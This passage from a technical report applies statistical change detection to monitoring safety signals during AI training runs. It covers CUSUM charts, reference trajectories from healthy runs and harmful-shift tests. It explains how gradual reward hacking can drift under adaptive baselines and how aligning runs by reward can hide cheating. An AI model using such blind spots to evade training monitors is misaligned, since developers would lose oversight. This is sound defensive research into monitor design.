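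Noise makes these limits approximate. If we treat the deviations from the baseline as independent, Siegmund's formula gives an alarm about every 38 readings when the gap equals the slack. But healthy drift at that slope would cause just as many alarms, so a developer would probably raise the slack or the threshold until the alarms stopped. At a slope of 0.005, the gap is only 0.1, and the average time between alarms falls from 940 readings without drift to about 415. Over 1,000 steps, the signal would move five standard deviations, but the developer would see only two or three alarms instead of one, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

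Self-starting charts have a similar problem with early changes, which become part of the baseline if they don't trigger an alarm quickly. Suppose the mean jumps by one standard deviation after 20 readings. Each new reading pulls the average of the past upward, and after another 20 readings the baseline has covered half the jump. The CUSUM peaks at about 4.1 and never alarms, even if we ignore that the jump also inflates the estimated spread. If the same jump comes after 100 readings, the chart detects it in about 12 readings.

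A rolling median moves to the new level once more than half of its window comes from after the change. In a run of 1.1 million steps, with a window of 1% of the run, that takes about 5,500 steps.

### Slow poisoning

In computer security, an attacker can exploit this adaptation by shaping the recent network traffic that an intrusion detector learns from. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, test such poisoning against a detector that learns the main patterns of variation in traffic, and develop a defence.

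In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) work out how quickly an attacker can change what a simple detector accepts. The detector stores the average of its training points, called the centre, and accepts any new point within a fixed distance of it. Each accepted point then shifts the centre. The best attack is to keep sending points just inside the boundary, in the direction of the behaviour the attacker wants accepted.

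If the detector has a memory of $n$ points, $i$ attack points move the centre by $i/n$ radii. If it remembers everything, they move it by at most

$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Starting from 100 points, an attacker needs 500 points to move the centre by five radii if the window is fixed, and at least 14,700 if memory is unlimited. Unlimited memory is much safer, but Kloft and Laskov note that it defeats the purpose of adapting. A larger fixed window is a compromise that slows the attack in proportion to the window's size.

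In the journal version of the analysis, Kloft and Laskov (2012) state explicitly that the detector learns only from points it has classified as normal. This restriction doesn't stop the attack, because the detector classifies every attack point as normal when it arrives.

If the attacker controls only a fraction $\nu$ of the data, the centre's expected displacement never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, however long the attack lasts. That limit is about 0.05 radii for an attacker with 5% of the data and one radius for an attacker with half. In simulations with 5% attack data, the centre closely followed the predicted path.

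This bound assumes that the harmless points are drawn independently from a fixed distribution centred on the detector's starting point, so they keep pulling the detector's centre back towards it. One version of the result also assumes that the detector accepts every harmless point. A second version drops that assumption but resets the detector to a safe state if it starts rejecting too many harmless points.

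A training run offers no such protection. Once training has changed the model, every later reading comes from the changed model, so no separate supply of healthy readings pulls the baseline back. In the bound, $\nu$ is 1 and the limit disappears. Learning also shifts healthy readings, so even they would not stay centred on the starting point. Even without anyone attacking the detector, ordinary training on tasks that reward cheating could raise the cheating rate slowly enough for the baseline to follow.

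### Partial repairs

One fix is to stop updating the baseline when readings look suspicious. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) does this in a simple way, adding an observation to the baseline only if it is within the chart's control limits. Stopping at a lower threshold works better for jumps. If the detector with $w = 0.05$ stops updating once its CUSUM passes 2.5, and resumes only when the CUSUM returns to zero, it catches the one-standard-deviation jump that it would otherwise miss. It does so at the 18th reading.

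Freezing the baseline doesn't help against a slope that never makes the total rise, and it can cause false alarms. If a few high readings freeze the baseline and healthy drift of 0.02 per step continues, the signal moves away from the baseline and sets off an alarm about 20 steps later.

A developer can also run a slow baseline beside the fast one and watch the distance between them. With weights of 0.005 and 0.05, a slope of 0.02 eventually separates the two by 3.6 standard deviations, although the gap takes a few hundred steps to develop. The distance reveals slow drift, but healthy drift separates the baselines just as much as harmful drift does. If learning moved the signal at a constant rate, the developer could treat the resulting distance as normal and set an alarm for changes in it. But entropy in reinforcement learning can fall sharply and then settle, so the distance would change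 in a healthy run too.

The developer can also set a fixed limit on how far the baseline may move in total. Unlike the other two repairs, this caps the harm that can build up unnoticed. It suits a cheating rate, because the developer can decide in advance how much cheating is too much. For a signal that healthy learning moves by 20 standard deviations over 1,000 steps, the limit must exceed 20, which leaves a lot of room for harm early in the run. A tighter limit would have to follow a reference trajectory from earlier healthy runs.

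## How do factories and hospitals monitor a process that is expected to change?

Factories and hospitals expect some measurements to change, because cutting tools wear down, chemical batches react, patients age and trainee surgeons improve. They therefore compare each reading with the value expected at that point, or with a limit on what they can tolerate. Each of their methods relies on an assumption that a training run may not meet.

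### Fitting a curve to the expected change

A regression control chart predicts each reading from something else the operator can measure, such as time or workload, and raises an alarm when the reading is too far from the prediction. The best-known version is Mandel's from 1969. *A Review and Critique of Auxiliary Information-Based Process Monitoring Methods* (Saleh, Woodall and colleagues, 2021) reports that Mandel used it to monitor the hours needed to handle and sort mail, after adjusting for the volume of mail. *A Regression Control Chart for Costs* (Mansfield and Wein, 1958) had already described such a chart for a freight yard.

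For a worn tool, the predictor is time. SAS's *Displaying Trends in Process Data* gives example data from a process that makes round parts, with eight diameters measured every hour. As the tool wears, the hourly average rises from 10.00 mm to 10.40 mm over 20 hours.

A straight line through the first ten averages rises by 0.033 mm per hour, and the averages scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.031 mm. If the operator extends the line and sets limits at three standard deviations, the chart alarms at hour 12, when the line predicts 10.41 mm but the parts average 10.29 mm. The wear is probably slowing down. A chart based on a logarithmic curve through the same ten averages, 9.99 + 0.137 ln(hour), allows for this and never alarms.

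| Hour | Average (mm) | Deviation from line | Deviation from curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.35 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 10.29 | −4.0, alarm | −1.5 |
| 13 | 10.27 | −5.5, alarm | −2.4 |
| 16 | 10.36 | −6.0, alarm | −0.5 |
| 20 | 10.40 | −8.9, alarm | −0.2 |

*Deviations are in standard deviations of the first ten averages around each fit.*

With the right curve, the chart can catch faults that a fixed baseline would miss. For example, an average of 10.20 mm would be ordinary in the first ten hours, but at hour 16 it is almost six standard deviations below the curve.

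Choosing the curve is hard because the line and the logarithm fit the first ten hours almost equally well. A developer who fits a trend to the start of a training run has the same problem. Entropy can fall sharply and then settle, and a straight line fitted to the fall would soon predict an impossible negative entropy.

A chart can also use a predictor other than time. In *Data-driven online monitoring of wind turbines*, Kenbeek, Kapodistria and Di Bucchianico (2016) studied a turbine whose main generator failed in December 2014. They predicted the temperature inside the turbine's housing from the temperature outside, using data from June to October 2013. The prediction was 7.5 °C plus 0.95 times the outside temperature, so about 26 °C was normal on a 20 °C day but far too hot on a freezing one.

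Over 21 months of data, 7% of readings were outside the limits, compared with about 0.25% for a healthy machine. For the generator's temperature, 12% were outside, mostly in the period before the failure. However, the study covered a single turbine, and the researchers already knew it had failed. Their baseline also included little cold weather, so they caution that the predictions may be less accurate in winter.

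### Limits based on what is tolerable

An acceptance control chart, which R. A. Freund described in 1957, needs no prediction of the trend. The process can drift, and the chart triggers an alarm only when the process level gets too close to one the user can't accept. The ISO standard *Acceptance control charts* (1993) gives the example of a die that stamps out machine parts. How fast the die wears depends on the hardness of each batch of metal, so nobody can predict the wear, but the chart shows when the die needs repair.

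The user chooses an acceptable level $a$ and a rejectable level $r$. The chart should almost never reject a process at $a$ and almost always reject one at $r$. Either decision is fine in the indifference zone between the two levels. A narrower zone requires more data.

Suppose a developer considers a 3% cheating rate acceptable and a 5% rate unacceptable, and wants at most a 5% risk of error at each. If every checkpoint attempts $n$ independent tasks, then approximately

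$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{a(1-a)} + \sqrt{r(1-r)}\right)}{r-a}\right)^2$$

This requires about 1,020 tasks per checkpoint, with an alarm above 3.9%. If the developer lowers the rejectable level to 4%, each checkpoint needs about 3,600 tasks.

According to ISO's *Control charts* (2020), the short-term spread must stay stable and be much smaller than the tolerance. As with any fixed ceiling, the developer must be able to measure the harm directly. The chart also raises no alarm below its limit, so cheating could rise from 0.1% to 2.9% without triggering one, even though a 29-fold rise may be the first sign that the model has found a loophole.

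### Comparing a batch with earlier good batches

Chemical plants that work in batches have a problem much closer to a developer's, because each batch follows a recipe through planned stages and then ends. Nomikos and MacGregor (1995), in *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes*, monitored a DuPont reactor that makes a polymer in about two hours. The laboratory usually took at least 12 hours to report on the product's quality, so an earlier warning would have been useful.

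Ten sensors recorded temperatures, pressures and flow rates at 100 points during each batch. The method has four steps:

1. For each sensor and time point, compute the mean and standard deviation across past good batches.
2. Subtract that mean from each reading and divide by that standard deviation, which leaves 1,000 deviations per batch.
3. Find the main patterns in which sensors deviate together, using a technique called principal component analysis. In 36 good batches, three patterns explained 57% of the variation.
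4. For a new batch, chart the strength of each pattern, and separately chart the deviations that the patterns don't explain.

A very strong pattern means that a familiar kind of variation has become extreme, while a large unexplained part means that the batch varied in a way the good batches didn't. The two note in an earlier paper, *Monitoring Batch Processes Using Multiway Principal Component Analysis*, that the method needs no examples of faults. But it responds to any departure from normal and may be worse than a specialised detector at finding a particular fault.

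While a batch is running, its later readings don't exist yet, but the patterns cover the whole batch. The most accurate solution is a separate model for every time point, which was expensive to compute and store at the time. Nomikos and MacGregor therefore compare three ways to fill in the missing part:

- **Assume no further deviations.** The unexplained part then reacts quickly to a fault, but the pattern scores react slowly, especially early on.
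- **Assume that the current deviations persist.** The pattern scores react faster, and this worked well in most of the cases they investigated.
- **Predict the rest from past correlations.** This gives scores close to their final values once at least 10% of the batch is complete, but can give wild scores before that.

They also analysed 55 completed batches, and their results show how far unusual batches overlap with bad ones.

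| | Poor or borderline product | Acceptable product |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual sensor readings | 9 | 6 |
| Ordinary sensor readings | 4 | 36 |

The four bad batches with ordinary readings may have had poor raw materials or some other fault that the sensors couldn't detect. A model could likewise become deceptive without affecting any signal the developer logs. The 36 good batches with ordinary readings are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers used the same analysis to choose the reference set.

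In a simulated live test, one of the borderline batches triggered alarms between time points 57 and 65, when four sensors deviated together. The readings then returned to normal, but the final product was still right at the quality limit. An operator at time point 70 who checked only the latest readings would have missed the problem.

Checking so many time points also creates false alarms. If each point had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a healthy batch would have a 63% chance of at least one over 100 points. Successive readings are correlated, so the true figure differs, but a limit that suits a single reading can still be too tight for a whole run.

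The method assumes that the batches are comparable. Every few hundred batches, the plant cleaned the reactor, which changed how it transferred heat. The reference data did not fit the first few batches after each cleaning, even though the reactor and the recipe were the same.

### Aligning batches that run at different speeds

If one batch reacts more slowly than another, the two are at different stages of the reaction at the same clock time. After both have finished, an engineer can rescale time so that both batches have the same length. A live monitor usually can't do this, because the current batch's end time is still unknown.

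One solution is to replace time with a progress coordinate, a measured quantity that shows how far the process has advanced, such as the share of the ingredients that has reacted. According to *Synchronization of Batch Trajectories Using Dynamic Time Warping* (Kassidas, MacGregor and Taylor, 1998), this quantity must always move in the same direction, start and end at the same values in every batch, and not be noisy. Some processes have no quantity that meets these requirements.

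Their alternative, dynamic time warping, comes from speech recognition, where people say the same word at different speeds. It stretches and compresses parts of two recordings until they match as closely as possible. If a signal reads 1, 2, 3, 4 in a normal batch and 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 in a slower one, the method matches each repeated value to its single counterpart, so the measured difference is zero.

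This helps when speed doesn't matter, but it can hide a fault in which a signal rises too slowly or gets stuck. Engineers can therefore also chart how much they had to stretch each batch.

### Patients and surgeons

Peihua Qiu and Dongdong Xiang's dynamic screening system applies a similar idea to patients. It uses repeated measurements from healthy people to estimate the mean and spread of a variable, such as cholesterol level, at each age. It then standardises a new patient's readings against these estimates and adds up the deviations with a CUSUM. A patient whose readings are always somewhat high for their age can trigger an alarm even if no single reading is extreme.

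Surgeons present a different difficulty, because those who take the sickest patients lose more of them, even if they are just as skilled. In 2000, Steiner and colleagues published a risk-adjusted CUSUM that accounts for this, as Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, recount. A model first predicts each patient's risk of death $p$. To detect a doubling in the odds of death, the chart then adds

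$$\ln\frac{2}{1+p} \text{ if the patient dies,} \qquad \ln\frac{1}{1+p} \text{ if the patient survives}$$

and, like any CUSUM, never goes below zero. The death of a patient with a 2% risk adds 0.67, while that of a patient with a 50% risk adds only 0.29. Survival subtracts 0.02 in the low-risk case and 0.41 in the high-risk case.

The same adjustment would help when the mix of training tasks changes. If a developer adds tasks with obvious loopholes, the cheating rate can rise even though the model's inclination to cheat hasn't changed. If each task had an expected cheating probability, the chart would count cheating as stronger evidence on tasks where healthy models rarely cheat.

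But those probabilities have to be accurate. Franck and colleagues extend the surgical chart to check whether a model's predicted probabilities still match what happens. Their example is an image classifier that distinguishes vehicles from animals. It was so overconfident from the start that their fitted correction lowers a stated 99% probability of a vehicle to about 66%.

Trainee surgeons have no period of competent work to use as a baseline. David Biau and Raphaël Porcher's learning-curve CUSUM therefore assumes the trainee is not yet competent, and signals when there is enough evidence of competence. Suppose a 20% failure rate is inadequate and 10% is adequate. Each success adds $\ln(0.9/0.8)$, or 0.12, to the score and each failure subtracts $\ln(0.2/0.1)$, or 0.69, so one failure cancels about six successes. With a threshold of 2, a trainee who never fails passes after 17 operations.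 An ordinary CUSUM can then monitor for a decline.

A developer could use this approach for safety training, where the model starts out unsafe and should improve. If there are too few readings, the model doesn't pass on a learning-curve chart, whereas an ordinary chart stays below its threshold, which a developer may mistake for good news. But someone still has to define an adequate failure rate and choose tests that the model can't pass by cheating.

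### A reference trajectory for training

The batch and patient methods have a common form that carries over to training. Let $p$ now stand for the progress coordinate, such as the step count, and let $x$ be the current value of a safety signal. The standardised deviation is

$$z = \frac{x - m(p)}{s(p)}$$

where $m(p)$ is the signal's mean across healthy runs at the same $p$, and $s(p)$ is its standard deviation across those runs. The curve $m(p)$, together with this spread, is the reference trajectory.

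Suppose that in healthy runs, entropy averages 0.90 at step 500, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.40 at step 2,000, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A new run with an entropy of 0.46 at step 2,000 has a $z$ of 3, so its entropy is too high. Against a baseline from step 500, the same reading would appear almost nine standard deviations too low. The reference trajectory accounts for both healthy drift and changes in noise because its mean and standard deviation depend on $p$.

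A CUSUM of these values can raise false alarms because healthy runs can differ from one another by a roughly constant amount, just as some healthy people always have higher cholesterol than others. If all the spread between runs comes from these constant differences, about one healthy run in six stays at least one standard deviation above the mean throughout. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, a run that stays exactly one standard deviation above the mean causes a false alarm at the 11th reading.

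The developer can reduce this problem by using the run's first readings to estimate its offset from the curve and then subtracting that offset. This again relies on an early baseline, but the baseline only has to measure the offset, because the curve accounts for the drift. Any harm already present in the first readings would still become part of the offset.

### Choosing the progress coordinate

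Reward is an unreliable progress coordinate, even though it is meant to show how well the model is doing its task. Reward hacking raises reward, so aligning runs by reward can make a cheating run look like a healthy run that is further ahead.

Suppose an internal activation score rises in healthy runs as the model gets better at solving problems, and also rises when the model cheats. The spread between healthy runs is 0.3.

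| Run | Step | Reward | Activation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Healthy | 2,000 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Healthy | 3,000 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Cheating | 1,000 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

If we align the runs by step, the cheating run has a $z$ of $(3.0 - 1.0)/0.3$, or about 6.7. If we align them by reward instead, its $z$ is zero, because healthy runs also score 3.0 when their reward is 0.8.

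More generally, suppose a harmful change shifts the signal by $b$ and the coordinate by $\Delta p$. If the reference curve has slope $m'(p)$, the deviation that remains visible is about

$$b - m'(p)\,\Delta p$$

In the example, $b$ is 2.0, the slope is 5 per unit of reward, and $\Delta p$ is 0.4, so the two terms cancel exactly. In other cases they would cancel only partly. The cheating would still be obvious if the signal were the cheating rate itself and healthy runs with high reward rarely cheated.

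Industrial charts can fail in a related way when they use a second, correlated variable to measure a process more precisely. These methods assume that the second variable's mean never changes. Saleh and colleagues review them and show that when this assumption is wrong, some shifts in the process become undetectable. They warn against using these methods in quality control.

The step count avoids this problem because nothing the model learns can change it. However, healthy runs may learn the same thing at different times. If a signal moves by 0.02 standard deviations per step, a healthy run that is 200 steps ahead looks four standard deviations off. If the reference runs also vary this much in timing, they widen $s(p)$ wherever the signal changes quickly, which makes the detector less sensitive there. Step counts also stop being comparable when the batch size or learning rate changes.

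Held-out loss, measured on text that the model doesn't train on, follows learning more closely and is less directly tied to the reward. The text must stay the same throughout, since training loss can jump when the data change, as it did between the two phases of the K2 Team's largest run. But held-out loss often flattens late in training. If it falls by only 0.01 over the second half of a run and each measurement has an error of 0.005, the estimate of how far the run has progressed can be wrong by a quarter of the run. During reinforcement learning, held-out loss may not fall at all, because the model is no longer learning to predict ordinary text.

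KL divergence or the change in the weights can measure a run's distance from the starting model at any stage. However, harmful learning can also increase this distance, so a run that is changing quickly for the wrong reasons may look more advanced than it is. The distance can also shrink, so different points in the run can have the same distance.

| Coordinate | Can reward hacking change it? | Main weakness |
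|---|---|---|
| Step count | No | Healthy runs learn at different speeds |
| Held-out loss | Possibly, but less directly | Flattens late and may rise in reinforcement learning |
| Distance from start | Yes | Mixes harmful and useful change |
| Reward | Yes, by definition | Can make cheating look like faster learning |

For repeated runs of one recipe, step count seems the safest default coordinate. If timing varies too much, a developer could instead use the model's score on tasks with secret, well-protected tests, because cheating on the training tasks wouldn't directly raise that score. Charting the coordinate against step count would also help. In the example, healthy runs need 3,000 steps to reach a reward of 0.8, so a run that gets there in 1,000 should be investigated, even if everything else fits the reference trajectory.

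### When no earlier run is comparable

DuPont had dozens of batches from the same reactor and recipe, but a developer training a frontier model may have no comparable earlier runs, because its current run is larger than any before it and uses new data and methods. The K2 Team, for example, trained its largest model only once.

Smaller runs are the obvious substitute. Developers already use them to forecast the loss of larger ones, but safety signals may not be as predictable. A small model may be unable to find a loophole that a large one exploits, so its cheating rate would stay at zero and give no reference for the large model. The gradient norm gave useful warning of loss spikes in small models but little warning in the K2 Team's largest run.

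Runs from an earlier generation may be closer in size but differ in other ways. In *DeReason*, entropy changed differently depending on whether the model had already been fine-tuned. Newer models may also have been trained on more text about AI evaluations, so from the start they might mention more often that they are being tested.

A developer can test a substitute before relying on it:

1. Fit the reference trajectory to the smaller or older runs.
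2. Use it to predict a larger or newer run that is already complete and that an independent test has found healthy.
3. Measure how far the prediction misses at each value of the progress coordinate.
4. Repeat this for several sizes or generations, to see whether the error is stable.

The prediction error then has to widen the limits. If the error is independent of the variation between healthy runs, the combined spread is

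$$\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $e$ is the typical error from using a substitute. With $s = 1$ and $e = 3$, the combined spread is about 3.2, so a harmful shift must be about three times as large to stand out. Families of models with public checkpoints, such as the K2 Team's six, would allow a first test of this kind. But with one run per size, it would be hard to tell an effect of size from chance.

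Developers can more easily obtain references for the parts of the process they repeat. A short fine-tuning run costs far less than pre-training, so a developer can run it several times with different seeds. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs show that repetition is possible for some reinforcement learning tasks too, although the runs in which the model learned to cheat couldn't serve as references.

For a large run, the developer could also restart training from one checkpoint with several seeds and compare the branches over the next few hundred steps. This would show how much each signal varies by chance alone at the current size and with the current data. But if the model had already begun to cheat by that checkpoint, every branch would start with the same harmful behaviour, and the comparison might show nothing unusual.

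## What can statistics guarantee when some changes are wanted and others are not?

A reference trajectory describes healthy training, but it doesn't show whether harm could be detected or how soon. Statisticians have an exact answer for a simple case, in which readings follow one known distribution before the change and another after it. Allowing for wanted changes usually slows detection, and if learning and harm affect the signals identically, no detector can tell them apart.

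### The fastest possible detector

In this theory, the log-likelihood ratio measures the evidence that the process has changed. For each reading, we divide its probability under the changed process by its probability under the healthy one and take the logarithm, so a positive value is evidence of a change. The best detector is a CUSUM of these values. For normally distributed readings and a rise of one standard deviation, each value is $z - 0.5$, which gives the familiar CUSUM with $k = 0.5$.

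The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D$ is the average evidence that each new reading supplies once the process has changed, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. Here it compares two distributions of a safety signal, whereas in reinforcement learning developers use it to compare two models' outputs. If the mean of a normally distributed signal shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D$ is $\delta^2/2$.

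Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, show that when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is about

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

where $\gamma$ is the mean time to false alarm. A threshold of $\ln\gamma$ is high enough to keep false alarms at least $\gamma$ readings apart on average, and after the change the CUSUM climbs towards it by about $D$ per reading. For one false alarm per 10,000 readings, $\ln\gamma$ is 9.2. A shift of one standard deviation has a $D$ of 0.5, so detecting it takes about 18 readings.

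Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the CUSUM achieves the shortest possible detection delay as the false alarm rate approaches zero. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal at any false alarm rate, a result that *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) still presents as the foundation of the field. Both proofs concern the worst-case delay, which for a CUSUM occurs when the change comes while its total is at zero.

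The formula slightly overstates the delay, since Siegmund's approximation gives about 15 readings for the same CUSUM. But it shows that small shifts slow detection more than strict limits on false alarms do. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only about nine readings, whereas halving the shift quadruples the delay to about 74.

A developer rarely knows in advance how far a harmful change will shift a signal. One option is to find the size of shift that best fits the readings so far and use it to compute the evidence of a change. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, for common families of distributions, this method detects changes asymptotically as fast as one given the size beforehand. However, the detector has to store past readings and repeat the search at every step.

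*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) describes a simpler method that can also allow for some wanted change. The developer specifies a range of healthy distributions and a range of harmful ones, then designs the CUSUM for the healthy and harmful distributions that are hardest to tell apart. Suppose learning can raise a signal by up to 0.3 standard deviations and harm raises it by at least 1. Those two distributions are then 0.7 standard deviations apart, so the detection delay is about 38 readings. If learning could raise the signal by up to 0.9, the gap would be only 0.1 and the delay about 1,840 readings.

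*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) applies this idea when only one of several possible experiments can run at a time. A developer who can run only one behaviour test per checkpoint has the same problem. As false alarms become rare, the procedure achieves the shortest worst-case detection delay while limiting how often it uses each experiment before the change.

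### Changes to ignore

Some changes are harmless but too large to include in a narrow healthy range. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (Lau and Tay, 2019) gives the example of an accelerometer that monitors a motor bearing. Its readings change when the bearing fails, but also when the motor goes from idle to active. The paper calls the switch to active a nuisance change. Its model has four known distributions, one for each combination of a healthy or faulty bearing and an idle or active motor.

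The obvious method has two stages. A set of CUSUMs first detects which change has happened, and if the motor has only become active, another CUSUM then tests for a fault. But if the first stage misclassifies a fault as a switch to active, the second stage starts from the wrong baseline.

Lau and Tay instead compare whole explanations of the recent readings. In a healthy explanation, the bearing is sound and may switch from idle to active at any point. In a faulty one, the bearing has failed and is either idle or active throughout. The alarm goes off when a faulty explanation fits much better than every healthy one. This approach beat the two-stage method in simulations, and Lau and Tay also tested it on data from a real bearing failure.

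A planned switch of data or learning rate in a training run is easier to handle than the motor's switch, because the developer knows when it will happen. The developer can give the CUSUM a new pair of distributions at that step, but must know what healthy and harmful readings will look like after the switch.

In *Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change*, Chen, Zuo and colleagues (2024) study a process that changes once, either for the worse or in a harmless way called a confusing change. A plain CUSUM compares the bad distribution only with the original one. If readings after the harmless change look more like the bad distribution than the original one, the CUSUM's running total rises and eventually causes a false alarm.

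The table applies this to learning and harm, using the levels from the simulations. The signal starts at 0, and all levels are in standard deviations.

| Level after learning | Level after harm | Plain CUSUM's average change per reading after learning | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | +0.12 | +0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.375 | +0.125 |

The plain CUSUM works when learning lowers the signal and harm raises it. If both raise the signal but harm raises it further, the developer can use a CUSUM that compares harm with learning instead of with the starting level, which in effect raises the slack from 0.6 to 0.95.

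Harm is hard to detect when it moves a signal in the same direction as learning, but less. For instance, answers might get much longer when a model learns to reason, and slightly longer when it learns to pad them for a grader. Suppose the signal averages 0 before any change, 0.5 after harm and 1 after learning. The plain CUSUM then climbs three times as fast after learning as after harm. A CUSUM that compares harm with learning doesn't work either, because a reading of 0 is closer to 0.5 than to 1, so it climbs before anything has changed.

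Waiting until both totals are high isn't enough. During a long healthy period, the second total can climb so far that it is still above its threshold when learning pushes up the first. Chen and colleagues propose two solutions:

- **S-CuSum** starts the second CUSUM only after the first has crossed its threshold.
- **J-CuSum** runs both from the start, but resets the second to zero whenever the first returns to zero.

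Both have a guaranteed delay of at most about twice the theoretical minimum, although the guarantee for J-CuSum is more approximate. J-CuSum was faster in all the simulations.

Chen and colleagues also prove how much longer detection takes when the detector must ignore a harmless change. The shortest possible delay is still about $\ln\gamma/D$, but $D$ is now the divergence of the harmful process from either the original process or the process after the harmless change, whichever is smaller. In the table's second row, harm puts the signal 1.2 standard deviations from the starting level but only 0.5 from the level after learning. Detecting the harm would take about 13 readings if learning couldn't move the signal, but because it can, even the best detector needs about 74.

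### Naming the change

A developer may also want to know which change has happened, because reward hacking may need a different response from a fault in the training data. The simplest method, the min-CuSum, runs one CUSUM for each change on a list. When the first CUSUM crosses the threshold, the method raises an alarm and reports the change that CUSUM tracks.

A longer list of candidates adds little delay. In *Worst-Case Misidentification Control in Sequential Change Diagnosis using the min-CuSum*, Warner and Fellouris (2023) explain that the threshold has to rise by the natural logarithm of the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, the increase is 3.0, which adds about six readings to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation.

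A detector can, however, name the wrong change. Warner and Fellouris prove that the risk of this error falls exponentially as the threshold rises if the candidate changes are closer to the healthy process than to each other in KL divergence. This condition holds when each change affects only its own signal and the signals are independent. A developer would therefore benefit from choosing signals that each respond to one kind of harm.

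It is harder to add ordinary learning to the list so that the detector can identify it instead of raising an alarm. Suppose learning and one kind of harm each move the signals by one standard deviation, in directions so similar that they end up half a standard deviation apart. They are then much closer to each other than to the starting point, so the condition fails. After learning, the CUSUMs for both changes rise, and noise can put the one for harm first.

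### Testing for harm itself

All of these methods require the developer to know how harm affects a signal. If the developer can measure harm directly, the test can ignore every other change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) presents such a test for models already in use, which encounter new kinds of data. The test raises an alarm only when the model's average error exceeds its original level by more than a chosen tolerance.

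The same test could track the cheating rate during training. It has three steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, estimate the baseline cheating rate and compute an upper limit for it that allows for sampling error.
2. After each new result, compute a lower limit for the average cheating rate since monitoring began.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. With ordinary limits, the risk of a false alarm grows with each check, as it did over the 100 time points of a reactor batch. A confidence sequence can keep the risk of ever raising a false alarm at 5%, however long the run lasts, but its limits are wider.

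The measure of harm must be bounded, as a cheating rate is, and the results must be independent. Drawing fresh tasks at random for each checkpoint would satisfy independence reasonably well, even though each checkpoint develops from the one before, but repeating the same tasks would not. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the error rate to drift, and the developer can replace the baseline with a fixed ceiling. Their test therefore needs neither a stable period nor a model of healthy learning, which makes it unusually well suited to a training run.

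The test can be slow to detect a late change because it uses the average since the start of the run. Suppose the baseline is 4%, the tolerance is 5 points, and the model cheats 4% of the time for 50 checkpoints and 20% of the time from then on. Even with no sampling error, the average passes 9% only after another 23 checkpoints. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of them does. False alarms will then happen eventually, but the developer can still control the average time between them.

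True labels can also be scarce, because someone may have to read a long transcript to decide whether the model cheated. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) address this by training a second model to estimate the first one's errors. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off that separates large errors from small ones, then track how many new cases have estimated errors above it.

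The second model doesn't have to be very accurate. In tests on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but still caught 40% to 90% of the large ones. The share of its flags that were wrong was almost always below 25%, although it sometimes reached 40%.

The method's false alarm guarantee depends on wrong flags not becoming more common than they were in the labelled data. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their tests, but training could easily cause larger ones. For example, a grader wrongly flags more transcripts as they get longer, and the test would count that rise as harm.

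In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that such assumptions are hard to check without labels. Their method combines many machine-made labels with a few true ones, and one of their tests uses a language model as the grader. Suppose a grader flags 13% of 10,000 transcripts. People then check another 200. The grader flags 26 of these, and the people confirm 20. The grader's rate is 3 points too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 10%.

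If the grader's only mistakes in the sample are those six wrong flags, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, compared with 2.1 from the 200 true labels alone. A bad grader makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the correction comes from fresh true labels in every round. Zhang and colleagues also adjust how much weight the machine-made labels get. The guarantee depends on the true labels being right, so it doesn't cover cheating that people also fail to recognise.

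### Ignoring small changes and gradual ones

A test can check whether a signal's current level is too far from where it started, instead of averaging over the whole run. In *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes*, Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025) test whether the mean stays within a chosen distance $\Delta$ of its starting value. Changes within that range are not a reason for an alarm, however many there are.

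They tested this on the blood glucose of a volunteer with type 1 diabetes, measured about every five minutes for 50 hours. The baseline was the first 100 readings, taken overnight. It included no meals, so it didn't represent what followed, just as the start of a training run doesn't represent the rest of it. Four standard methods all raised an alarm before any reading left the normal range of 4 to 12 mmol/L, whereas the new method, with a $\Delta$ of 4, never did.

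The method first divides the readings into stretches with a constant mean, then compares each stretch with the baseline, so a long average doesn't hide a late rise. It needs a stable baseline and assumes that the mean moves in steps. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) covers means that drift smoothly. In many of its simulation settings, an earlier method missed the relevant change more than 90% of the time.

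Someone still has to choose $\Delta$. For a cheating rate, it can be the declared tolerance. For a signal with no known harmful level, such as entropy, any $\Delta$ wide enough to allow healthy learning may also allow harm.

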